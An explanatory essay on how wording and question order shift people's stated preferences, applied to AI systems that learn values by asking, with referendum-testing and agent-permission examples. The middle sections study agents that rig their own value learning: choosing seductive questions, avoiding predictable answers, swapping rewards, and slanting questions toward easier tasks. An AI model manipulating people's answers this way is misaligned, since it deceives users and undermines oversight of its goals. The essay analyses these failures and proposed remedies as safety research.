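This doesn't mean that 91% of their choices were arbitrary. The page did not show the two replies side by side, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so a few may have noticed without objecting. Some explanations also fitted the original choice better than the substitute. But a developer who asks annotators for reasons gets only weak evidence that their preferences are real. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also gave fluent reasons for choices that a coin flip had influenced.

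### The questions about reporters

Answers can also move when only the order of the questions changes. In the 1948 survey about Communist reporters, asking first about American reporters in Communist countries raised support for admitting the Communist ones from 37% to 73%, as Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, report. (Some accounts put the lower figure at 36%.)

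The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Stark and colleagues argue that this norm can have this effect only if people accept it, like one side better than the other, and don't think of the norm until the second question. Few questions meet all three conditions as well as this one did in 1948, and the effect was considerably smaller when researchers repeated the experiment in 1980.

Stark and colleagues tested a similar pair of questions, about whether businesses and trade unions may donate to political campaigns. In a 1947 survey, asking about unions first raised support for business donations from 14% to 24%. Between 2013 and 2015, the same change of order raised it by about 4 to 6 points in the countries that met the conditions, which were the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain. The 36-point jump is an extreme case, but a reward model would still learn a shift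 of a few points in the same direction on every question.

Question order doesn't affect everyone's answers. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith examined a later version of the reporters experiment. Among people willing to admit Communist reporters, nearly everyone also wanted access for American reporters, whichever question came first (96% and 99%). Among people unwilling to admit them, support for American reporters was 40% when that question came first and 22% when it came second. The two groups seem to differ in whether they hold a firm principle. But Smith notes that question order also affected who ended up in each group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

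### Whether there is a value to find

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the reporters survey to argue that many human values are underdetermined. Some Americans in 1948 probably had settled views on press freedom or national security. Armstrong suggests that most had a mild attachment to both, and that whichever question came first made one of them more prominent. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which answer reflected their real value, because there was no fact about it until someone asked. He expects underdetermined values to be even more common on issues that do not exist yet, which people will have to fit into moral frameworks that were not made for them.

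If he is right, the logistic formula assumes something that many people lack. Applied to the reporters survey, it gives admitting Communist reporters a score 0.53 below refusing them in one order and 0.99 above in the other. Neither score is a noisy measurement of a true one. Pooling the two groups in equal numbers would give 55% in favour and a lead of 0.20, but those figures depend on half of the people having seen each order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about differences between people, arguing that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference" and that the score partly reflects how developers sampled and combined the answers.

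Armstrong concludes that someone has to choose how to settle underdetermined values, and that this choice is not neutral. He gives the example of deciding whether people's behaviour when drunk shows what they truly value. A sober person will probably make that decision. The problem is more serious if the system asking the question benefits from a particular answer.

The survey researchers Kalton and Schuman call the use of "multiple questions, contexts, and modes of research" the one strong defence against misleading answers. An opinion that stays the same across several wordings and orders is probably not a product of any one of them. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise treat stability over time, agreement across wordings and a link with behaviour as signs of a genuine preference. In the end-of-life study by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants would have passed part of this test, since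 they wanted comfort care overall whichever option the form had pre-selected.

*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) gives the reply some further support. Its survey method separately estimates a person's ideal answer to a question and how important the question is to them. Changing the order of two questions shifted their relative importance by about 8 percentage points, but had only a weak effect on the ideal answers. People may therefore hold steadier positions than their raw answers suggest. This is less reassuring for tradeoffs, where the asker wants to know the relative importance of two goods. The daughter may be certain that she wants her father both safe and at home, but still be easily swayed on how much of one to give up for the other.

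Asking in several ways also works best for people whose answers agree. When someone's answers differ, it reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. A developer could extend the formula with a term for question order. The reporters survey would then give a score of about 0.23, which is just the midpoint between the two orders, with the order adding or subtracting 0.76. Adding a third version, in which people first answer a question about Soviet spies, would probably change the score. It might be more honest to have the model record the whole range, and to treat a wide range as a reason to go back and ask the person concerned.

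Experiments could find out how many value questions are like this. In 2019, Irving and Askell called for such work in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that machine-learning researchers lack the training to study how people answer questions about values, and that social scientists can start before AI improves, because people can play the part of the machine. They wanted to test, for example, whether asking "Do you prefer A or B?" gives less accurate answers than asking for a preference in light of a particular argument. In the method they discuss most, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. They warn that this could amplify the biases of a poor judge, although it could reduce those of a good one.

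They also admit that the answer people would give after unlimited reflection may not be well defined for actual humans. To look for signs of this, researchers could ask two groups the same questions about a moral issue in opposite orders, then give everyone the same arguments and several days to think. If the groups' answers still differed, that would support Armstrong's view, at least for that issue. If the difference disappeared, people might have found a value they had held all along, or the shared arguments might have given them a new one.

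## A learner that can choose the question to get the answer it wants

Wording can shift people's answers even when nobody gains from the shift. But suppose an AI system learns what people value by asking them, and its designers then score it on how much of that it delivers. The system will score higher if people ask for something easy to deliver. If it can also predict how people respond to different wordings, it has an incentive to choose the wording that gets that answer.

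### Cake or death

Armstrong has explored this problem since 2012 with a thought experiment named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent doesn't know whether it ought to give people cake or kill them. It can ask someone, and it treats the answer as settling the matter. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it earns a point per cake if the answer is cake, or a point per death if the answer is death.

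In one version, a dull question gets the answer "cake" and a seductive question gets the answer "death". Armstrong gives no probabilities, so assume that each question works 90% of the time. The agent's expected scores are then

dull question: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

seductive question: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8

The agent therefore asks the seductive question. It can do so without lying, since every statement in the question may be true, and afterwards it does exactly what the person told it to do. It would give up as much as 1.6 points to ask this question instead of the dull one.

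If the agent could make three cakes but cause only one death, the two scores would swap and it would ask the dull question, so it has no particular preference for death. Anyone who observed it only under those conditions might conclude that it asks fair questions.

In the original version, from *Cake, or death!*, the agent chooses whether to ask at all. It starts out giving the two goals equal probability, so a cake is worth half a point to it and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it judges its future actions by these current values, asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, because it can go straight to causing three deaths, so the agent prefers not to ask.

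Armstrong's first correction makes the agent judge each outcome by the values it will hold after hearing the answer. Asking is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the agent asks. But the correction fails if the agent has already worked out that the person will say "cake", because asking is then worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent's goal changes only when someone actually gives the answer, not when the agent predicts it, so it doesn't ask.

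*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists several other ways an agent could influence the answer, such as asking when people are tired, using a word in a different sense from theirs, or picking a convenient example. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from a few examples could ask about whichever case leads to the rule it prefers.

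It could also choose whom to ask. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the world contains 100 people like Harry, who would say "cake", and one Gertrude, who would say "death". The agent must create 1,000 new people and can decide how many will resemble each. Even if it had to ask someone at random, creating 1,000 Gertrudes would raise the chance of hearing "death" from about 1% to 91%. In a more realistic case, an agent might influence what people read for a year before asking for their views.

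### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem mathematically. A history h is the full record of what the agent did and observed. A reward function R gives every complete history a score, and so represents a goal the agent might have. A learning process uses a complete history to assign each reward function a probability, written P(R | h). In the cake example, it gives the cake goal a probability of 1 if the history contains the answer "cake".

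This definition is deliberately broad. It even covers an agent that writes "death" on the ground, reads it and adopts it as a goal. Armstrong and colleagues then ask which of the processes it covers should count as learning.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, including questions. For any policy, one can calculate the average reward function the agent will end up with:

average = sum over histories h of P(h | policy) × [sum over R of P(R | h) × R].

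A learning process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards, and riggable otherwise. In the cake example, the average is 0.9 × cake + 0.1 × death with the dull question and 0.1 × cake + 0.9 × death with the seductive one, so the process is riggable. The care-planning assistant's learning process is also riggable if the assistant treats the daughter's answer as settling what she values and can choose between a wording that leads 70% of families to pick the residence and one that leads 50% to pick it.

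An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change, and its actions can only provide evidence about those facts. Writing μ for a possible environment, the condition is

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal.

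| What the child expects | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whoever the child asks, but the choice of parent can change the answer |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent |

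Riggable processes can also be wasteful. Suppose banking earns the child 10 points, medicine earns 1, and asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 9 points and asking the father yields 1. Yet asking her is the worse action under both goals, and the child already knows her answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of waste if one reassigns which goals go with which answers.

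They also mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask users for a secret password. It indirectly earns a reward when someone enters the right password, so it has an incentive to tell them the password.

### Why an unchanged average is not enough

An agent can make a person's answer worthless without changing the average answer it expects. Suppose it considers the person equally likely to prefer cake or death. An honest question then has an even chance of getting either answer. If the agent instead forces the person to answer by tossing a coin, the chances are still even, so this option does not make the process riggable, but the answer no longer depends on what the person values. If the coin toss is slightly quicker than a conversation, the agent will choose it.

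Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the agent gains much more. A coin toss decides whether it will play white or black at chess, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that a white victory will be the rewarded result is 50% whether it swaps or not. But if it swaps, it only has to lose, which is far easier than winning.

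Armstrong had already proposed a stronger test in a 2015 paper, that the average should stay the same given any fact. In the coin-toss example, given that the person prefers cake, an honest question leads to the cake goal every time, but a forced coin toss does so only half the time. In the chess example, given that the coin landed heads, the swap changes which side the agent needs to win.

The same distinction matters when checking a real system by its totals. Suppose one wording leads 70% of families to choose a residence and another leads 30% to do so. In half of the cases, the residence is easier for the care-planning assistant to arrange, and in the other half home care is. If the assistant always uses the wording that favours the easier option, half of all families will still choose the residence, so the yearly totals will look balanced even though 70% of families chose the option that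 was easier for the assistant. This process is riggable under the 2020 definition, which also applies after the assistant has found out which option is easier, but an audit that compared only the totals would miss the rigging.

### Learning what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. The agent pursues the goal it would have learned if it had followed a fixed policy chosen by its designers. They compare this with a message in an envelope. If the agent must pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent must instead pursue the goal the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

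They tested this on a grid of 12 squares. A simulated robot started next to some money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The father stood one square away and the mother two squares away in the opposite direction. The money was worth 10 points if banking was the right goal, the stethoscope was worth 1 point if medicine was, and each step subtracted 0.1 points. The ordinary agent considered both goals equally likely until it visited a parent, and it adopted the answer of the first one it visited. The counterfactual agent's fixed policy was to visit the mother, so it pursued the goal she would have named. The table shows the scores of the best policies the agents learned, with the mother's answer counted as correct.

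| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
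| The same answer, with either equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent behaves like the one in the original cake problem. It avoids a conversation whose result it can predict, and it credits itself with 4.9 points because it still treats banking as half right. This failure occurs whichever parent is the authority, but the result in the third row depends on which one is. If the father's answer were correct, the ordinary agent would average 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The experiment shows that the remedy removes the motive to avoid or repeat questions. It does not show that an agent using the fixed policy will ask the right person.

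It also cannot show that the fixed policy uses the right question. The agent will pursue cake 90% of the time if the designers choose the dull question and death 90% of the time if they choose the seductive one, even though it makes no attempt to influence the answer. Removing the agent's motive to change the wording is an improvement, but the designers' wording still affects the result. The care-planning assistant's designers would have to decide whether the hypothetical question mentioned the risk of a fall or the chance of staying safe.

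*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the fixed policy as one designed to have minimal influence on the person's feedback. This aim makes sense if the person already has a view, but many values are underdetermined, and in those cases there may be no uninfluenced answer. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong considers having an AI system estimate how someone would react to many short questions that nobody asks. He expects the reactions to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, but not at random, so the pattern would still be informative.

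Each real question can also affect the answers to later ones. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests that an agent could ask one or two questions before they changed the person's attitude and tainted later answers. A commenter replied that the first answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually think longer about a subject as they go on. Designers who choose a fixed policy face the same issue, because they must decide how much the person gets to think before the hypothetical answer counts.

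The remedy can also make an agent ignore a genuine change of mind. Suppose the daughter learns during the conversation that a carer could stay overnight, and decides that her father should remain at home. If the fixed policy never mentions the carer, the assistant will go by what she would have said had she not known about the carer. Designers could include the carer in the fixed policy only if they thought of it beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that an uninfluenceable process takes a lot of work in advance, including defining "asking", and that a process people can modify along the way will almost certainly be riggable.

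### Whether a Bayesian learner would have the motive

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a prominent design, an AI system treats a person's goals as unknown, infers them from what the person does, and works towards them. Armstrong argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) that this design would be prone to manipulation. Two other AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, disagreed in the comments.

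Their reply rests on how a Bayesian learner works. The learner starts with a probability, called a prior, for each thing the person might value, and updates these probabilities according to how well each possible value explains the person's answers. If the values were fixed before the agent's first action, its questions can change the evidence but not the values. A learner that accurately models how a leading question affects the answer will not count that answer as strong evidence.

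In the cake example, suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the person prefers cake, and that the dull question always gets an honest answer. Which question it asks then depends on how it understands the seductive one.

| What the agent assumes about the seductive question | Expected score, dull question | Expected score, seductive question |
|---|---|---|
| It gets "death" 90% of the time whatever the person values, so the answer means nothing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
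| It gets honest answers, so "cake" is 90% likely | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| It gets "death" 90% of the time, and the answer is still honest | 1.2 | 2.8 |

An agent that makes the first assumption learns nothing from the seductive question. It would still think cake was 90% likely to be right, bake one and expect 0.9 points. The dull question is better because it would reveal the cases in which the person really prefers death. An agent that makes the second assumption is wrong about people and might be misled, but it has no reason to prefer the seductive question. Christiano made this point, saying that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that would manipulate people in the way Armstrong described, even one with a bad model of them.

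The third assumption again gives the learner a motive to choose the question that will get the answer it wants. Taylor suspected that Armstrong's agent used one model to predict what people would say and a different, conflicting model to interpret it. As far as she knew, nobody had recommended such a design.

Armstrong answered that the two models need not conflict. One predicts what people will do, and the other infers their values, for example by assuming that people are perfectly rational. Suppose the first model predicts that someone who is forced to take heroin will ask for more. The second could infer that the person likes heroin when forced to take it, which fits the prediction. In the same way, it could infer that people prefer death in situations where somebody asks them the seductive question. This preference would exist before the agent did anything, and the agent would both predict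 the answer correctly and take it as honest. The seductive question would again be worth 2.8. Christiano replied that having two models was already odd, since a learner would usually have one model that includes people's values.

The conclusion Armstrong describes is absurd for heroin, but a similar conclusion is less absurd for a preference that someone forms while answering. If the daughter has no settled view of how much safety is worth until a message draws her attention to falls, "she prefers the residence when asked about falls" may describe her accurately. Christiano and Taylor's reply is convincing for values that people already hold and report with some error, but it is weaker for constructed preferences, because the learner has no earlier value to recover.

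Even when people's values are settled, someone has to tell the learner how their answers depend on those values. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent cannot learn this from data, because it observes the answers but never the values. Designers often assume that people choose more or less rationally, but answers that the agent has tampered with need not fit that assumption. Christiano doubted that anyone would build a good enough model of how values produce behaviour, but he objected that this is a different problem from a motive to manipulate.

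A learner with a good model may still have a reason to pressure people, because it benefits from knowing more about what they value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* notes that this could lead it to interrogate them forcefully. Koen Holtman pointed out another gap in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal account of the 2020 paper. If designers give an agent the fixed goal of making its teacher smile, the learning process is uninfluenceable because the agent has nothing left to learn, but the agent could still drug the teacher. The definitions protect only the process that selects the goal, so people are safe only if the goal itself rules out harming them.

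### Explanation and manipulation

An alternative is to forbid manipulation directly. This requires distinguishing manipulation from explanation, and Armstrong doubts in *How much can value learning be disentangled* that there is a sharp line between them. Helpful experts simplify, leave out details, stress what matters and play down what would confuse the listener, but so do skilled manipulators. Requiring honesty isn't enough either, since someone can manipulate people by choosing the order in which to tell them the whole truth.

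Armstrong suggests that the only difference may be whether people end up with a better understanding. But that is hard to measure, and an agent rewarded for people's understanding has an incentive to manipulate them. One commenter was less worried, arguing that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so judging whether teaching has improved someone's understanding depends partly on values.

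Another commenter showed that better information can lead to a worse choice. Suppose someone thinks two options are worth 1 and 2, when they are really worth 1/2 and 2/3. She would correctly choose the second. If an adviser gives her accurate information about the second option only, she will lower her estimate of it to 2/3, leave the first at 1 and switch to the worse option, even though her beliefs are now closer to the truth. In the commenter's view, an adviser who did this on purpose would be manipulating her.

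Armstrong does not consider the situation hopeless, because developers can prohibit extreme practices even without an exact boundary, and a system whose values are close to ours has less need to manipulate us. The second point is of limited help when a system defers to a person, since it often does so because it doesn't know what that person values.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reviews later proposals in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and concludes that the problem remains unsolved. One proposal, by Max Harms, would penalise an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. This would discourage good advice as well as manipulation. Harms accepts that it would even deter an AI from discussing the history of philosophy, and offers it as a stopgap.

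Another proposal is to build an AI that provides relevant information but doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this distinction fits our ordinary idea of manipulation fairly well. But he objects that nobody can explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and that beliefs and desires are closely connected. An AI that works to change what people believe will therefore also affect what they want.

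This objection is strongest for the task Byrnes has in mind, in which an AI explains surprising discoveries to people. Deferral often requires less. The care-planning assistant could check that the daughter understood the figures for falls and still have nothing to gain from either choice. It would have to select and word those figures, which could still influence her, but it would no longer search for the wording most likely to get a particular answer.

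### How far present systems fit the model

The usual way of training language models on human comparisons lacks an important part of the model because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, learning a reward function and optimising for it are typically separate stages. The questions have all been answered before the system starts optimising, so their wording may have influenced the answers, but not because the system stood to gain. The stages are less separate if developers keep collecting new answers about the system's outputs and updating the scores as training continues.

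Some methods don't use questions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a predictor watches a person who is still discovering what they like and estimates their preferences from their actions. Because it only watches, it cannot choose a question that steers the person's answer. If it began to act on its estimates, for example by recommending things to try, it could influence what the person discovered.

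Agents that ask questions while they work are closer to the model. Claude Code writes a question and its options, then acts on the answer, so the answer partly determines what counts as success. The agent in Anthropic's trial strongly influenced the analysts, but it had instructions to take a side, so the trial did not test whether an agent would favour the easier option without such instructions.

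Training could produce this behaviour even if the agent never planned to manipulate anyone. Suppose developers reward an agent for completed tasks, and some wordings make users more likely to choose the simpler task. The agent will complete more tasks when it uses those wordings, so training will tend to reinforce them. This is an inference from how reinforcement learning works, and the grid experiment is not evidence that it happens in language models.

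Researchers could test whether an agent slants its questions toward easier options by randomly varying which option is less work for the agent while keeping everything that matters to the user the same. An honest agent might still mention that one option would take longer, since a user may want to know that. It would be more worrying if the agent also began to describe the easier option as safer, or stopped mentioning that option's drawbacks.

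## Having someone other than the asker write or test the question

When an asker stands to gain from a particular answer, someone else can write the question, or at least test it. Britain has its referendum questions tested because a government that holds a referendum usually cares how it turns out. The Electoral Commission, an independent body, tries out the government's question on members of the public and can recommend a different one.

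### The ballot questions of 2014 and 2016

The Scottish Government, run by the pro-independence Scottish National Party (SNP), published its proposed question on independence in a consultation paper. The British government put its question on European Union membership into a bill in 2015. Both governments accepted the change the Commission recommended.

| | Scottish independence, 2014 | EU membership, 2016 |
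|---|---|---|
| Government's proposal | "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" (Yes/No) | "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" (Yes/No) |
| Tests | Interviews with 203 people, and 10 focus groups with 62 people | 24 long interviews, 65 short ones and 5 focus groups |
| Main objection | "Do you agree" seemed to invite a yes | It named only one option, and "yes" meant no change |
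| Wording adopted | "Should Scotland be an independent country?" (Yes/No) | The proposal with "or leave the European Union" added (Remain/Leave) |

Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports that participants in the Scottish tests found the government's "Do you agree" question clear and could give the answer they intended. But many, including supporters of independence, thought it was biased. Ashcroft's *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question* (2013) quotes a voter who felt free to say no but found that "it goes against the grain with that word". Participants expected the wording to sway only people who were very undecided or "easily led".

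In 2013, the Electoral Commission tested the question in an earlier EU referendum bill and worried that it could confuse people about whether Britain was already a member. It suggested two replacements, one with yes-or-no answers and one that named both remaining and leaving. In 2015, the government proposed the yes-or-no version word for word, but the Electoral Commission (2015) now advised against it. The Commission was concerned that campaigners and some members of the public saw the question as favouring one side and might not accept a vote to remain as legitimate, though it did not itself think the question was "significantly leading".

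### What the tests could and could not detect

Interviews are good at finding words that people misread or resent, because the interviewer can ask what a phrase means to them, but they are worse at finding uncommon misunderstandings. Ipsos reported that almost all participants knew independence meant separation from the rest of the UK. But These Islands' *It's the way you ask them* (2023) reports a poll of 1,037 Scottish adults in which 7% said yes to independence and also chose to remain in the UK. Two-thirds of that 7%, or about 5% of the electorate, said Scotland could do both.

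These Islands is a pro-union group, and its follow-up question, which began "Do you believe that Scotland can", may have encouraged people to answer yes. But its result is compatible with the Ipsos finding, because 5% of the 265 people in the Ipsos tests would be only about 13, few enough for "almost all" to be accurate. Yet 5% of voters can decide a close referendum. McEwen adds in *A Question of Fairness?* that even the improved question left open what an independent country would involve.

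Interviews can also reveal whether people think a question is biased, but they don't measure how much it changes votes. In 2013 the Commission advised that some people would have positive or negative associations with "remain a member", but it found no evidence that the phrase changed how participants would vote (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013*, 2013). A few dozen interviews would probably miss a shift of a few percentage points, though. People also often misjudge what influences them, as did the estate agents who denied using the listed price.

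The Commission also invites comments, and on the EU question it heard mostly from one side. Renwick and Hazell report in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* that the UK Independence Party, which wanted Britain to leave, sent in its views, and many members of the public then sent similar or identical text. Labour made no official submission. Even an impartial tester can therefore depend on who complains. Interviews about a ballot paper also would not have revealed how the new wording would work in the campaign. Renwick and Hazell doubted it would be neutral there, because "Leave" was an easy slogan and two groups had already put it in their names, while their opponents had settled on the clumsier Britain Stronger in Europe.

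No test could show that the final wording was neutral, because nobody has a neutral question to compare it with. These Islands treated its remain-or-leave question as the more neutral one and concluded that the yes-or-no question favoured independence. Ballot Box Scotland's *BBS EXCLUSIVE Poll Analysis* (2024) replies that a pro-independence group could use the same figures to show that "remain or leave" favours the union. These Islands also argues that the yes-or-no question picks up support from people who misunderstand independence. But most Scots voted to remain in the EU, so many may now like the word "remain" for reasons unrelated to the UK. The Herald (2021) quotes the law professor Aileen McHarg, who thought that "remain or leave" might have been the more neutral wording in 2016 but "certainly isn't now".

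The governments had already decided on the two options when the Commission tested the wording of the question. In Ballot Box Scotland's poll, independence was the most popular of four options for Scotland's future, and more powers for the Scottish Parliament within the UK was the least popular. But more powers won when people had to choose between just those two, which even a perfectly worded question about independence would not have shown.

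### How much the rival wordings changed answers

In two experiments, random groups of Scots answered different questions about independence. PR Newswire's *Ashcroft Poll Reveals Bias in SNP'S Referendum Question* (2012) reports the results of a poll of 3,090 people by Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer. *Would the Scots vote for independence?*, by Ford, Johns and Garry, describes a 2021 experiment with 2,837 people, and The Herald gives approximate percentages for it.

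| Question | Support for independence, 2012 | Support for independence, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" | 41% | Just over 50% |
| The same, with "agree or disagree" | 39% | Not asked |
| "Should Scotland be an independent country?" | Not asked | About 48% |
| A choice between independence, or leaving the UK, and remaining in it | 33% | Below 45% |

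The phrase that the Commission removed seems to have raised support by about 2 points, which could be chance. Offering "remain" as an alternative lowered support more, by 8 points in 2012 and at least 5 in 2021, although Ford and colleagues call the 2021 difference only "just about" statistically significant. Yet according to Renwick and Hazell, the people who tested the final Scottish question did not raise the worries about yes-or-no answers that came up over the EU. How much people complained about a wording was a poor guide to its effect on support.

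Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* describes two 2015 polls that compared the government's question with versions close to the final one. When the yes-or-no answers were dropped, the lead for staying in fell from 18 points to 10 in ICM's poll and from 27 to 18 in ComRes's. These estimates are rough because the samples were split. Leave won in 2016 by just under 4 points, so an effect of this size could have decided the result if it had lasted through the campaign, but nobody knows whether it did.

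YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) reports a test in which swapping the "yes" and "no" answers made almost no difference. More than 2,300 people answered each of two yes-or-no questions, one asking whether Britain should remain in the EU and the other whether it should leave. Remaining led by 7 points when it was the "yes" answer and by 8 when it was the "no" answer. Swapping the answers changes the lead by twice the effect of "yes", so the best estimate is that "yes" reduces a side's lead by half a point, give or take roughly 3 points. The larger gaps in the other two polls therefore probably did not come mainly from the appeal of "yes". Naming the option of leaving may have caused them, and some of the difference may be chance.

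All of these people were answering a survey, but Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015) studied real votes in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*. Before California's 2010 election, a court ordered changes to the ballot wording of two measures, but Fresno County kept the old wording. The difference in wording affected the vote on a little-noticed measure about state and local tax revenues, but had no statistically significant effect on a heavily campaigned measure to overturn the state's global-warming law. Fresno's voters may differ from other Californians, but the result fits the idea that wording matters less once people have heard plenty of argument.

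There is usually no campaign before a deferral message. The daughter may have thought about her father's care for months, like a voter at the end of a long referendum debate. But if the care-planning assistant raises something she has never considered, she is closer to the Californians voting on tax revenues, and the wording of its message is likely to matter more.

### A warning from the surrounding software

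In a coding agent, the model usually writes the description of the action it wants permission for. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes that the harness, the program around the model, should display its own reason for asking above that description. A checker in the harness decides before each command runs whether it needs permission, and the reason for flagging a command appears in a separate labelled row. A model might describe a command as tidying up old files, but the user would already have read that the command deletes them permanently.

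Joshi also suggests allowing one-tap approval only when there is no flag, and letting people refuse but not approve from a locked phone. A request should never be answered automatically, as questions in Claude Code were when they expired after a minute. The drawbacks are an extra row on the screen and slower approval on phones.

Joshi tested the ordering in Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, using scripted replies instead of a real model. The tests confirmed that the checker's reason comes first, but did not show that this helps people make better decisions.

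Such a warning is useful because a programmer wrote the rule behind it before the case arose, so the model cannot reword it to make approval more likely. On a value question, though, the programmer has to decide what deserves a warning. If the assistant's software flagged every option that raised the risk of injury, the daughter would first read a warning about her father staying in his house, but would see none about moving him out after forty years. Making it harder to approve than to refuse is sensible for deleting files, where refusing is usually the safe choice, but neither of the father's possible living arrangements is safe in that sense.

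### A second author

A second model, or a person, could rewrite the assistant's question before the daughter sees it. If the rewriter gains nothing from either answer, this removes the motive to slant the wording, but a slant can have other causes. A copy of the same model would probably share its preferences, since the agent from Anthropic's trial usually chose the same methods when it had no assigned lean. A different model has its own habits, and the summaries that Alessa and colleagues studied often changed the tone of the original though no one had asked for that. A human editor may also have strong feelings about care homes.

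The rewriter also needs more information than the assistant's draft question contains. From the draft alone, it can balance a sentence about falls with one about the house, but it cannot know that the assistant left out the night carer. To catch that, it would have to read the father's file and the list of local services, which is nearly as much work as writing the question from scratch.

An agency could instead have two people write the question, one wording it to favour the residence and the other to favour the house, and then compare the answers to the two versions. In the 2021 experiment, nationalists and unionists each preferred the wording that brought their side the most support, so partisan authors may be good at finding wordings that change people's answers.

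### Different wordings for different people

Suppose the agency sends each version to 100 families at random, and 70% say yes to the residence under one version and 45% under the other. The 25-point gap suggests that the answer depends on the asker, including whether a majority says yes. With 85% and 60%, the gap would be the same size, but most families would choose the residence either way. As with the reporters survey, averaging the two results would not remove the effect of the wording.

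With 100 families per version, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 38 points. With only 20 per version, the same percentages would be compatible with no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap of 5 points around an even split, the agency would need nearly 1,600 families per version.

Finding no gap between two versions of a question is only partly reassuring. YouGov's two versions produced very similar results, but both offered yes and no as answers, and the other pollsters found differences when they changed those answer options. Two versions that both leave out the night carer could also produce identical results.

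The method is risky because whoever runs the comparison learns which wording gets the answer they want. Ashcroft accused the SNP of picking the version most likely to produce the result it wanted. An agency that earned a fee from the residence could run the same experiment and use the 70% version for everyone. That is a good reason for an outside body to run the comparison and publish both versions with their results.

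### Both wordings for one person

When only one person will answer a question, the assistant can't compare groups, but it can show that person both wordings. Whether this shrinks the framing effect probably depends on how the assistant does it. These Islands asked everyone in its poll both the yes-or-no question and the remain-or-leave question, one near the beginning and one near the end, with the order reversed for half of them. Among people with an opinion, support for independence was 45% on the yes-or-no question and 37% on the other. Earlier polls, which had put the questions to different people, typically found 48% and 40%. The gap was 8 points either way, so answering both questions did not noticeably reduce it.

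In the moral-judgment experiments that McDonald and colleagues pooled, people who answered both versions of a problem still changed their judgments with the wording. But someone who sees the two versions at different times may not connect them. When Zhang and colleagues put both probabilities in one prompt, language models changed their advice much less often, though people may not react the same way.

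An assistant can easily put both wordings into one message when they are equivalent. It can write that the father has a 10% yearly risk of a serious fall at home and a 90% chance of avoiding one, which adds only a few words, though one figure still has to come first. With emphasis framing, no second wording completes the message, because the assistant could always add another true consideration. Each addition makes the message longer and the earlier points easier to overlook.

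If the assistant asks twice and gets different answers, it can ask about the difference. When These Islands did this, most of the people who had chosen both independence and the UK thought the two were compatible. The daughter might explain that "safe" made her think of her father's loneliness, or she might realise that she hasn't made up her mind. Asking again takes more of her time, and she may not welcome it on a difficult day.

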